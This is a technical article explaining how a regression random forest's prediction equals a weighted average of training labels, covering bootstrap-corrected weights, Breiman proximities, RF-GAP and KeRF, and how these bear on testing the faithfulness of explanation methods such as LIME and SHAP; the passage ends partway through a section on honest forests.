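# Random forests as weighted averages of their training labels, and the faithfulness of LIME and SHAP

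## What is a faithful explanation of a prediction?

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts by averaging the outputs of many decision trees. Forests are often accurate, but nobody can see at a glance how several hundred trees produced one number. The people who depend on that number, such as a refused loan applicant, a doctor, or the engineer who maintains the model, may want to know where it came from. Explanation methods give them a short summary, usually a list of scores. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly. There are several ways to check this, and an explanation can pass one check and fail another.

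### Trees and forests

Supervised prediction starts from a table of past cases. Each row is a training example, with the input features of one case, such as a borrower's income and number of open accounts, and a training label, which is the known outcome, such as how much of the loan the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm uses the table to build a model, which then predicts the label of a new case, called the query, from its features. The task is regression if the label is a number and classification if it is a category.

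A decision tree sorts examples using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether income is below 30,000. Each answer leads either to another question or to a final cell, called a leaf. A regression tree predicts the average label of the training examples in that leaf. To build the tree, the algorithm looks for the question, or split, that best separates high labels from low ones, then repeats the search within each of the two groups.

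A tree with one split can show most of the problems with explanations. Suppose four training examples have a single feature, with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The tree splits at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. The query, 0.5, falls in the right-hand leaf, so the prediction is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Inputs of 0.1 and 50 would also get a prediction of 1. The prediction stays at 1 until the input crosses 0, where it drops straight to 0.

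Single trees are easy to read. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) recalled showing Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and they easily found the slow district in it. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Trees are also unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get quite a different tree with almost the same error.

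A forest averages over that instability. The standard recipe comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample, which the algorithm draws from the training set at random and with replacement, so that some examples turn up several times and about a third do not turn up at all. At each split the algorithm then considers only a small random selection of the features. The trees come out different, and in regression the forest's prediction is the plain average of theirs. (In classification the trees' outputs count as votes.) Averaging helps to the extent that the trees make different mistakes. For trees whose predictions have the right overall mean, Breiman proved that

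error of the forest ≤ ρ̄ × average error of a tree,

where both errors are mean squared errors on new data and ρ̄ is a weighted correlation between the errors of two independently grown trees. The gain can be large. On a letter-recognition data set, Breiman reported that the forest got 3.4% of test cases wrong and a single tree 12.4%.

A forest is harder to read than a single tree because each prediction combines a hundred or more paths, each from a tree with its own splits and its own sample of the data. A patient reader could still follow any one tree. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. The whole model can be inspected as a long list of splits and leaf averages, and a printout of that list would be a perfectly faithful explanation of every prediction, but it would be too long to be useful. Faithfulness becomes a problem only when an explanation leaves something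 out, as any explanation short enough to read must.

### Which features, or which training examples?

Geertsema and Lu (2023) point out in *AXIL*, a paper on tree models, that a prediction can be explained through the columns of the training table, which are features, or through its rows, which are training examples. Feature attribution scores each input feature for its part in one prediction, and instance attribution does the same for each training example. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call instance attribution "data attribution" and observe that it traces a prediction back to training, whereas feature attribution takes the trained model as given.

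The one-split tree has only one feature, so the feature answer attributes the whole prediction to it. The instance answer is more informative, because it shows that the labels at 1 and 2 each contribute half of the prediction and the labels at −2 and −1 contribute nothing. Neither answer can replace the other, because people need them for different purposes. A loan applicant who wants a different decision needs the feature answer, since she might be able to change a feature but cannot change a stranger's repayment record. An engineer looking for mislabelled records needs to know which records contributed to the prediction.

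The methods discussed here fall into the same two groups. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the forest's outputs on artificial inputs around the query and uses the coefficients as feature scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each feature a share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory. Smoother weights are the coefficients on the training labels in the weighted sum that gives the forest's prediction.

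LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, while the smoother weights come from the forest's own arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that such an origin makes an explanation more faithful. In their view, a claim that a method is inherently interpretable still has to be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language models whose internal weights many researchers had treated as an explanation until others tested the idea and doubted it.

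### Faithful to what?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition requires an accurate account of the reasoning process behind the prediction. For a forest, that process is just splitting and averaging, so the two definitions are closer than they are for a neural network. They still differ, because two models can learn identical behaviour from different data.

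Both definitions concern the model, and a correct description of a model may be a poor description of the world. If a forest has learned a false pattern, a faithful explanation will show that pattern. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation matches the model, from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model matches the data.

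Whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the data depends on its purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant refused by the bank needs to know what its model responded to, so a feature that the model never reads should get no credit for the decision. A biologist looking for genes that affect how a tumour responds to a drug does not much care which of several correlated genes one particular model happened to pick, so it can be useful to spread credit among them all. Chen and colleagues also trained a mortality model without body mass index. A version of the Shapley calculation that accounts for correlations in the data still gave body mass index some credit, because it varies along with features that the model did use. That result is reasonable as a finding about health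 data but wrong as a description of the model. The distinction matters legally for lenders in the United States. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a creditor who turns someone down must state the principal reasons, and that those reasons must describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored.

Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on the explanation. They also imagine a text classifier with a bogus explainer, which highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted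 punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. Measuring faithfulness is very hard for language models. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls it an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process and have to use proxies. With a forest, they can observe the whole process, including what happens when they alter the query or the training data.

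### Four tests

*Output agreement* is the least demanding test. It checks whether the explanation reproduces the model's output at or near the explained input. For surrogates, this is usually called fidelity, and *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) measures it against the original model's outputs rather than the true labels. Agreement at a single point is very easy to achieve. The lines x + 0.5 and 3 − 4x both equal 1 at the query of 0.5. The first implies that a larger input would raise the prediction and the second that it would lower it, but the tree predicts 1 for any larger input. Requiring agreement over a whole neighbourhood rules out both lines, but the result then depends on the neighbourhood's width, because a constant 1 matches the tree at every input above 0 and at none below.

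The *input-change test* checks whether an explanation predicts how the output changes when the input changes. Both sloping lines fail it. It is unclear what would pass, even for a tree with one feature and one split. The claim "this feature has no effect" is correct for any downward step smaller than 0.5 and wrong for any larger one, so the feature has no single right score.

With more features, there are more choices to make in testing an explanation, and those choices can reverse how explanations rank. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published criteria that test explanations by altering inputs, and prove that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses an invented model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that gives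 those four numbers is perfect under a criterion that tests predictions of single changes, and its top two features are 1 and 2. But deleting both of those lowers the score by 14, while deleting 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so an explanation with 3 and 4 on top scores higher under a criterion that rewards damaging deletions. Under a criterion that keeps only the top two features and deletes the rest, an explanation with 2 and 3 on top does better, because keeping only those two lowers the score by 13, while keeping only 1 and 2 lowers it by 19. The three criteria disagree because they test different claims about the model, not because of measurement error, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice among them has to depend on the explanation's purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of feature-scoring methods, recommends using several metrics and reporting where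 they disagree.

All such tests can mislead, because deleting or replacing features can create an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike any the data would produce. A model's output on such an input may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real ones.

The *label-change test* checks whether an explanation predicts how the output moves when a training label changes while the query and tree structure stay fixed. If the label at 1 rises from 1 to 2, the right-hand leaf averages 1.5, so the prediction rises by a half, as a weight of one half implies. An explanation that gave the example at 2 a weight of one, and every other example zero, would also reproduce the original output exactly (1 × 1 = 1), but it would fail the test because it predicts no change. An explanation can pass this test and still fail the input-change test. The weights are one half and one half for every query above 0, so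 at a query of 0.01 they don't show that the prediction will drop if the query falls slightly further.

Probing the tree with new inputs can't settle the label question either. Suppose we train a second tree on only two of the examples, those at −1 and 1. It also splits at 0, and it gives the same output as the first tree for every input. But its right-hand leaf holds one example instead of two, so raising the label at 1 by one unit raises the leaf's prediction by a whole unit.

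The *removal test* goes further by retraining the model. It checks whether deleting the training examples that the explanation ranks highest moves the prediction most. In the one-split tree, the examples at 1 and 2 have equal weights, but removing them has different effects. Without the example at 2, the new tree still splits at 0 and predicts 1. Without the example at 1, the gap between zeros and ones runs from −1 to 2, and a split at its midpoint falls on the query at 0.5. The prediction then depends on how the software breaks ties, and a query at 0.4 would get 0. Without either example, only zeros remain and the prediction is 0, so the effect of removing an example also depends on which others have been removed.

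Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, make the same point about full-sized models. The examples that matter most when deleted may not be the ones that matter most when their labels are flipped, so they tested both, retraining the model each time. Geertsema and Lu state that their weights measure sensitivity to labels in the fitted model and do not estimate the effect of retraining.

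Removing training examples and retraining the forest may not test faithfulness at all. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only the responses of a fixed model, so it excludes tests that involve retraining. The result of a removal test also depends on the learning algorithm, which makes a bad result ambiguous. The explanation may have misdescribed the original forest, or it may have described it correctly and the algorithm grew a different forest without the removed examples.

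## How does a forest's prediction become a weighted average of training labels?

In the one-split tree, two training labels each contributed half of the prediction. The prediction of a regression forest of any size is also a weighted average of training labels. Once the trees are built, the forest only averages the labels within each leaf and then averages the leaf values across trees, and an average of averages is itself a weighted average.

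### From leaf averages to weights

Take one tree and a query x, and let N(x) be the number of training examples in the leaf that x reaches. The tree predicts the average of their labels, so each of these examples contributes its label divided by N(x), and all the others contribute nothing. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, expresses this as a weight for every training example i:

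wᵢ(x, tree) = 1/N(x) if example i is in the same leaf as x, and 0 if it is not.

Writing yᵢ for the label of example i, the tree's prediction is the sum of wᵢ(x, tree) × yᵢ over the whole training set. A forest of T trees averages T of these sums. The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can gather all the terms that contain the same label. The forest's weight on example i is then the average of its weights in the individual trees:

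wᵢ(x) = (1/T) × [wᵢ(x, tree 1) + … + wᵢ(x, tree T)]

prediction(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

The weighted average equals the forest's prediction exactly. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one because the same is true of each tree's weights. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the same derivation and concludes that a forest is a smoother, meaning a predictor whose output is a weighted sum of training labels. The weights vary by query and depend on the labels, which help determine the splits, so the identity applies to a trained forest.

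Suppose six training examples, A to F, have the labels 10, 12, 20, 22, 30 and 40. A forest has three trees, each grown on all six examples without bootstrapping. The query lands in a leaf with A, B and C in the first tree, with B and C in the second, and with C and D in the third.

| Example | Label | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest weight | Weight × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1.11 |
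| B | 12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/18 | 3.33 |
| C | 20 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 8.89 |
| D | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3.67 |
| E | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 17. The trees themselves predict 14, 16 and 21, and the mean of those is also 17.

C has the largest weight because it shares a leaf with the query in every tree. A and D each share a leaf with it in only one tree, but D's weight is 1.5 times A's because D's leaf holds two examples and A's holds three. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015), a survey of the theory, notes that examples in crowded leaves generally contribute less than those in sparse leaves. E and F have no weight, although their labels may well have affected where the trees split.

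Meinshausen used the weights differently, to estimate the whole range of likely outcomes as well as their mean. In the example, labels of 12 or less carry 39% of the weight and labels of 20 or less carry 83%, so the weighted median is 20, three above the forest's prediction. An ordinary forest can't estimate this range because it stores only the mean of each leaf. Meinshausen's version records every training example in each leaf. Anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation needs the same record, or has to rebuild it by running the training set through the trees again.

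### Repeated draws

So far every example in a leaf has counted once. But in Breiman's standard recipe, each tree gets its own bootstrap sample, so the label of an example drawn twice counts twice in its leaf's average. An example left out of the sample doesn't count, even if its features would take it to that leaf.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2020), in *Random forest estimation of conditional distribution functions and conditional quantiles*, give the corrected formula. Let cᵢ(t) be the number of times that example i appears in the sample for tree t, and let M(x, t) be the number of draws in the query's leaf, including repeats. Then

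wᵢ(x) = the average over all trees of cᵢ(t)/M(x, t),

where a tree contributes zero if example i and the query are in different leaves. These weights are still non-negative and still sum to one.

The correction can change the answer noticeably. Suppose the first tree's sample had contained A twice, B once and C not at all, and the leaves in the other two trees were unchanged. The first tree would then predict (10 + 10 + 12)/3 = 10.67 instead of 14, and the forest would predict 15.89, but the uncorrected weights would still give 17. The correct weights on A, B, C and D would be 2/9, 5/18, 1/3 and 1/6.

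Meinshausen's formula uses the uncorrected weights. It counts each original example once, even though the trees in that paper grow on bootstrap samples. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps treat the corrected and uncorrected weights as two different estimators and prove that, under certain conditions, both converge to the true distribution of outcomes as the training set grows. A statistician who wants quantiles can therefore use either. But only the corrected weights explain a particular forest's prediction. The uncorrected ones give 17 for a forest that predicts 15.89, so they fail on output agreement. They also fail the label-change test, because they give C credit in the first tree, where changing C's label would have no effect.

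Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps report that, as of 2020, quantregForest, the package that accompanied Meinshausen's method, did not follow the published formula. For each tree, it picked one example at random from the query's leaf and used only that label. A user can check any package's weights by multiplying each training label by its weight, adding the products, and comparing the total with the forest's output.

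### Forests as nearest-neighbour methods

The weighted form predates Meinshausen's paper, which credits it to a 2002 version of Lin and Jeon's *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors* (2006). A nearest-neighbour method averages the labels of the k training examples closest to the query, using a distance measure chosen by the analyst. A forest has no such measure, but Lin and Jeon showed that it still averages over what they called potential nearest neighbours.

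*Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum of k-Potential Nearest Neighbors* (Fernández-González, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2019) defines a k-potential nearest neighbour using a box with the query at one corner, a training example at the opposite corner, and sides parallel to the feature axes. The example is a k-potential nearest neighbour if the box contains at most k training examples, including the one at the corner. Suppose there are two features, the query is at (0, 0), and the examples are at (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The boxes for the first three contain no other examples, so all three are potential nearest neighbours for k = 1. The box for (3, 3) contains all four examples, so (3, 3) is a k-potential nearest neighbour only if k is at least 4.

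A leaf is also a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a leaf that contains both the query and an example contains all of the smaller box between them. If the leaf has at most k examples, so does the smaller box, which makes the example a k-potential nearest neighbour. So when trees grow without bootstrapping until every leaf has at most k examples, only k-potential nearest neighbours can have any weight. The splitting rule affects only how much weight each of them gets.

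The neighbours are called "potential" because which of them are nearest depends on the choice of distance. Under most ordinary distances, any point inside the box is closer to the query than the far corner is, so the k nearest examples all come from the set of k-potential nearest neighbours. This set can be large, however. *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics* (2019) cites Lin and Jeon for its expected size, which is of the order of k(log s)^(d−1) for s examples and d features. With many features, knowing that the weights fall on potential nearest neighbours doesn't much narrow down which examples receive weight.

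Lin and Jeon left bootstrapping out of this analysis. Fernández-González and colleagues put it back, and found that more distant examples can then get some weight, because a bootstrap sample may happen to omit everything closer. They derived an upper limit for trees with one example per leaf. If an example's box contains m of the n training examples, counting itself, then its weight, averaged over all possible bootstrap samples, is at most

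(1 − (m − 1)/n)ⁿ − (1 − m/n)ⁿ.

This is the probability that a sample includes the example but none of the others in its box. In a large training set, the limit is about 63% for an example alone in its box, 23% with one other example in the box, and 3% with three others. Even with bootstrapping, the forest's weights are therefore concentrated on examples near the query, where "near" means having few other examples in the box.

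Once a forest has been grown, its weights can be found by counting, as in the formulas above. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* describes the exact weights in Breiman's original algorithm as unknown because nobody has a formula that gives them directly from the training data, without growing the trees. Fernández-González and colleagues derived such a formula for forests that split at random.

Unlike a textbook nearest-neighbour method, a forest adapts its neighbourhoods to the data. Curth and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples and two fully grown trees. Several splits separate the examples equally well, and each tree uses a different one. The trees agree close to either example, so the forest predicts that example's label there. They disagree between the two splits, so the forest predicts the average of both labels there. The forest therefore uses one neighbour in some places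 and two in others, without anyone choosing the number.

Later methods kept the weights but used them differently. *Generalized Random Forests* (2016) uses them to estimate quantities other than an average outcome. It replaces the fixed distance-based weights of older local methods with forest weights. *Distributional Random Forests* (2020) handles several outcomes at once, choosing splits so that the joint distribution of outcomes varies as little as possible within each leaf.

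### Why Breiman's proximity gives a different answer

Another long-standing measure of closeness in forests is Breiman's proximity, the share of trees in which two points fall in the same leaf. Analysts have used proximities to map a data set, find outliers and fill in missing values, and it would be natural to use them as weights too.

In the six-label example, the query's proximities to A, B, C and D are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1/3. They sum to 7/3, so we divide by that to get weights of 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The weighted average is

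(10 + 2 × 12 + 3 × 20 + 22)/7 = 116/7 ≈ 16.57,

whereas the forest predicts 17.

The difference comes from the sizes of the leaves. Using normalised proximities is the same as pooling all three leaves into one list of seven entries and averaging the list. The first tree supplies three of the seven entries, so it gets a weight of 3/7 instead of 1/3, and since it has the lowest prediction, the result is too low. If all the leaves had been the same size, the two calculations would have agreed.

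Pooling the leaves in this way is itself a prediction method, and an early one. In *Bagging survival trees*, Hothorn, Lausen and colleagues (2003) predicted how long patients with breast cancer or lymphoma would survive without a further event. For each new patient, they collected the observations in all the leaves that the patient reached and drew a single survival curve from them. *Generalized Random Forests* names the proposals of Hothorn and colleagues as the closest precedent for its own view of forests.

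A kernel method weights each training label by a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Scornet (2015), in *Random forests and kernel methods*, showed that a slight change to the definition of a random forest turns it into a kernel method, which he called KeRF. As *A simplified directional KeRF algorithm* (2024) explains, the change is to pool all the leaves that contain the query instead of averaging them one by one. The similarity function is then Breiman's proximity. According to *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, the kernel form matches a forest with infinitely many trees up to negligible terms, but with three trees and unequal leaves it was off by 0.43. Scornet also found that KeRF compared favourably with ordinary forests in experiments, but KeRF can predict well and still explain an ordinary forest's predictions poorly.

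### Out-of-bag predictions and RF-GAP

Besides leaf size, bootstrapping is another reason why proximities fail to reproduce the forest. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) points out that Breiman's definition ignores which examples each tree was trained on. Classification trees usually keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class. When they do, two training examples from different classes cannot share a leaf in any tree trained on both, even if the examples are almost identical. As a result, the proximities exaggerate how well the forest can separate the classes.

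The usual remedy for this optimism is the out-of-bag prediction. For a given training example, it averages only the trees whose bootstrap samples omitted that example, roughly a third of the forest. None of those trees has used the example's label, so the error of these predictions is a fair estimate of the error on new data. The R package randomForest uses a variant of the proximity that counts only the trees that omitted both examples in a pair. This variant doesn't reproduce the forest's predictions either, because each leaf averages only the labels of examples that the tree did use.

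Rhodes and colleagues' own measure, RF-GAP, treats the two examples differently. It considers the trees that omitted example i, and asks how much each of them relied on example j. An early version of the formula recorded only whether j was in the tree's sample. The later form, which Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026) give in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, counts repeated draws:

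p(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) × the sum, over the trees t in Sᵢ where i and j share a leaf, of cⱼ(t)/M(i, t).

Here Sᵢ is the set of trees that omitted i, |Sᵢ| is its size, and c and M are the same counts as before.

In regression, these proximities reproduce the out-of-bag predictions. In a tree that omitted i, the prediction for i is the sum of cⱼ(t)yⱼ/M(i, t) over the examples j in i's leaf. The out-of-bag prediction averages these sums over the trees in Sᵢ. The terms containing yⱼ add up to p(i, j)yⱼ, so the out-of-bag prediction is the sum of p(i, j)yⱼ over j. This is the corrected weight identity, restricted to the trees that omitted i. A new query was in no tree's sample, so the restriction excludes no trees and RF-GAP gives the ordinary smoother weights.

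Suppose the query in the six-label example is itself a training example, and only the second tree was trained on it. Suppose also that A, B, C and D each appear once in the samples for the first and third trees. The restriction excludes the second tree, so the out-of-bag prediction is the mean of 14 and 21, or 17.5. The RF-GAP weights on A, B, C and D are 1/6, 1/6, 5/12 and 1/4, which also give 17.5.

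The values p(i, j) and p(j, i) generally differ because different trees omitted i and j. Some methods for drawing maps of the data need a symmetric measure, which averaging the two values provides. Aumon and colleagues report that this keeps much of the practical benefit, but the averaged values are no longer the weights in the forest's predictions.

Rhodes and colleagues tested the result on 19 public data sets from the UCI repository. They trained a forest on 80% of each data set, used several kinds of proximity from that forest as weights, and compared the resulting error rates with the forest's own. On the training data, RF-GAP matched the forest's out-of-bag error rate exactly in 11 data sets and came within 0.8 percentage points in the other eight. On the held-out data, it matched the forest's error rate in every data set except one about cars, where the gap was 2.3 points. They attribute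 the gaps to random tie-breaking between classes. Breiman's proximities matched much less closely on the training data. In a data set of sonar signals, their error rate differed by 14.5 points from the forest's out-of-bag error rate of 16.9%.

Equal error rates are weaker evidence than equal predictions, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different cases. The proof covers individual predictions, so the experiment is best read as a check that the software matches the algebra.

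### Averaging and voting classifiers

The proof above is for regression, but the experiment was on classification. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a forest can combine its trees in two ways. An averaging classifier takes the share of 1s in the leaf the input reaches in each tree, averages these shares over the trees, and predicts class 1 if the result is above one half. This average is a regression prediction on 0/1 labels, so the weight identity still holds. In a voting classifier, each tree rounds its share to a vote for one class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes.

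A forest's prediction may not match the weighted average of the labels if each tree rounds its share of 1s to a vote. Suppose the query's leaves in three trees contain five examples each, and the numbers of 1s are three, three and none. Two trees vote for class 1, so the voting forest predicts class 1. The average share, which is also the weighted sum of the labels, is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4, so the averaging forest predicts class 0. For this reason, Curth and colleagues claim only that averaging forests are smoothers. The two forests can still have the same trees. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* notes that for 0–1 labels the standard splitting rules for regression and classification build identical trees.

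The two kinds of forest agree when every leaf is pure, meaning that all the examples that determine its value belong to one class. Each share is then 0 or 1, so there is nothing to round. Rhodes and colleagues' proof for classification depends on this condition. Forests often meet it because the randomForest package grows classification trees down to single examples by default. The condition fails if the user limits the depth of the trees or requires larger leaves, or if two examples have the same features but different labels. The weighted average may then favor one class while a voting forest predicts the other.

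Agreement on classification error in the test on 19 data sets also doesn't confirm that the weights on individual examples are right, because the leaves are pure. In a pure leaf, all the weight goes to the same class however the method divides it among the examples. The early RF-GAP formula, which ignored repeated draws, therefore gives the same class totals as the later one, which counts them. A regression forest is a stricter test because the division of weight within a leaf changes the prediction.

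### Computing the weights

Computing the weights takes little more than knowing which leaf each example reaches in each tree, which standard forest software can usually report. The first step is to run the training set through the forest and store the leaf numbers in a table, with one row per example and one column per tree. A second table holds the number of times each example appears in each tree's bootstrap sample. Explaining a prediction then means running the query down every tree, finding the training examples that share its leaf in that tree, and adding cᵢ(t)/M(x, t), divided by the number of trees, to each one's total.

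Computing the weights for a single prediction takes little work. A forest of 500 trees, the default in randomForest, with about five draws in each leaf, requires around 2,500 additions, so at most about 2,500 training examples can have any weight. Computing the weights between all pairs of examples, for instance to map a whole data set, can take much more. With a million examples and 100 trees, comparing every pair in every tree would take 10¹⁴ comparisons.

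Aumon and colleagues avoid most of that work by representing each example as a long list with one position for every leaf in the forest. An example reaches only one leaf per tree, so nearly all the positions are zero. Multiplying a query's list by a training example's list, position by position, and adding the products gives the training example's weight for that query. In the six-label example, the query's list has 1/3 at each of the three leaves it reaches. At the same leaves, C's list has one over the leaf's size, which is 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. The products are 1/9, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to C's weight of 4/9. Aumon and colleagues call this leaf-normalised measure KeRF, although Scornet's KeRF pools the leaves and gives C a weight of 3/7. For RF-GAP, the query's entries are 1/|Sᵢ| for the trees that omitted it and zero for the rest, and the training example's entries are cⱼ(t) divided by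 the number of draws in the leaf.

Stacking the lists into two matrices and multiplying them gives all the exact weights at once, and software for sparse matrices skips every pair of examples that never share a leaf. The running time is proportional to NT(h + λ), where N is the number of examples, T the number of trees, h their average depth and λ the average number of examples in the leaf that an example reaches. For deep trees, h and λ are small compared with N, so the time grows almost in proportion to N rather than N². On one million examples from Higgs, a particle-physics data set, the calculation took less than a minute and less than 16 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to train the forest. The method saves less time when trees are shallow. If every tree had only two equal leaves, each example would share a leaf with half the training set in every tree,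 so there would be few pairs to skip.

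## Are the weights really linear if the labels shaped the trees?

In the six-label example, C has a weight of 4/9. If its label rises by 9, from 20 to 29, and the trees stay the same, the prediction rises by 4, from 17 to 21. But the algorithm chose the splits using the old labels. If it regrows the forest with the new label, some splits may move, and the prediction may rise by a different amount.

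Suppose the first tree makes a single split on one of two yes-or-no features. The first feature separates A, B and C from D, E and F, and the second separates A and B from the other four. The algorithm picks the split with the smaller sum of squared differences between the labels and their leaf averages. With C at 20, the sums are 219 and 250, so it uses the first feature, and the query lands with A, B and C. With C at 29, the sums are 381 and 167, so it uses the second. Assume the other two trees keep the same splits. If the query now lands with A and B, the first tree predicts 11 and the forest predicts 19, a rise of 2 instead of 4. If it lands with C, the first tree predicts 30.25 and the forest predicts 25.4, a rise of 8.4.

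### Linear and adaptive smoothers

A smoother is linear if its weights don't depend on the training labels. Ordinary linear regression is linear in this sense, and so is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the neighbours from the features alone. A forest's prediction is a weighted sum of labels, but the labels helped determine the weights, so Curth and colleagues call forests adaptive smoothers.

Totally randomised trees are an exception. The algorithm chooses their splits without the labels and uses the labels only to compute each leaf's average. If C's label changes and we regrow the forest with the same random draws, every split stays the same and the prediction changes by exactly C's weight times the change in the label.

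Two claims still hold for an ordinary forest. The weights reproduce the prediction exactly, and they give the exact change in the prediction when a label changes but the trees stay fixed, which is the label-change test. Both claims follow from the arithmetic of the finished trees, regardless of how the algorithm built them.

Claims about refitting don't survive. In a linear smoother, the weight on a label also gives the effect of changing that label and fitting the model again. Textbook formulas for the influence of a single observation rely on this, and so does the standard formula for variance. If the labels contain independent noise with variance σ², a linear smoother with fixed weights has

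variance of the prediction = σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the six-label example, the squared weights add up to 0.315, so the formula gives a variance of 0.315σ². Curth and colleagues point out that neither kind of formula applies directly to trees.

### How closely the splits follow the labels

Statisticians have a measure of how closely a fitted model follows its own training labels, called degrees of freedom. Imagine keeping the inputs fixed, drawing new noise for the labels many times, and refitting the model each time. The degrees of freedom are

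(1/σ²) × the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance between an example's label and the model's prediction for it.

For a linear smoother, the effective degrees of freedom equal the sum of the weights that training examples' labels get in their own predictions. If a tree's splits were fixed in advance, its degrees of freedom would equal its number of leaves, because each example in a leaf of m examples gives its own label a weight of 1/m, and these weights add up to one per leaf. Any degrees of freedom beyond the number of leaves come from searching for splits that fit the labels.

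Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, measured the excess for single trees on simulated data with 100 training examples. Their estimates, averaged over ten simulations, were:

| Leaves | 1 feature | 5 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

A tree with one leaf requires no search for a split and has one degree of freedom, as its weights imply. A tree with two leaves follows its training labels about three to five times as closely as its weights imply. The excess grows with the number of features because more features give the algorithm more chances to find a split that happens to fit the noise.

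Averaging trees doesn't remove this dependence. Curth and colleagues found that single trees and forests grown the same way had the same degrees of freedom on average. Random feature selection reduces the dependence, at least in trees of limited depth. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) estimated that whole forests had fewer degrees of freedom when the algorithm considered fewer features at each split.

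### Testing the variance formula

Curth and colleagues also tested the variance formula on forests. They used a standard simulation with five features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and labels from the equation

Y = 0.1e^(4X₁) + 4/(1 + e^(−20(X₂ − 0.5))) + 3X₃ + 2X₄ + X₅ + noise.

They trained on 500 examples with a noise variance of one. They kept the inputs fixed, drew the labels 20 times, and regrew the forest each time. Then they compared the actual variance of the forest's predictions with the variance given by the formula. They repeated this procedure ten times with new inputs.

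For forests of a given depth, the formula ranked the variances correctly but substantially underestimated them. The one exception was fully grown trees at their own training inputs, where each prediction is the example's own label. A confidence interval calculated from a single forest's weights would therefore usually be too narrow.

The formula understates the variance mainly because it leaves out how the weights change when a forest is regrown, not because the weights depend on the labels. Curth and colleagues grew a second set of forests on shuffled labels and then filled the leaves with the real ones, so the splits carried no information about the real labels. The formula understated the variance of these forests even more. In a third version, they grew trees on shuffled labels but kept the same trees for all 20 draws, and the formula then worked very well. Using the real labels to choose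 splits partly offsets the variation in the weights, because it makes some tree structures more likely than others.

### Honest forests

Label dependence causes a separate problem because, in an ordinary tree, the same label can influence where a split falls and then count toward the average on one side of it. If an example's label is unusually high by chance, the algorithm may isolate it in a small leaf and predict that high value for every query that lands there. Wager and Athey (2015) present evidence in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that forests with small leaves can overfit outliers in this way. Near the edges of the feature space, their predictions may then fail to approach the truth however much data they get.

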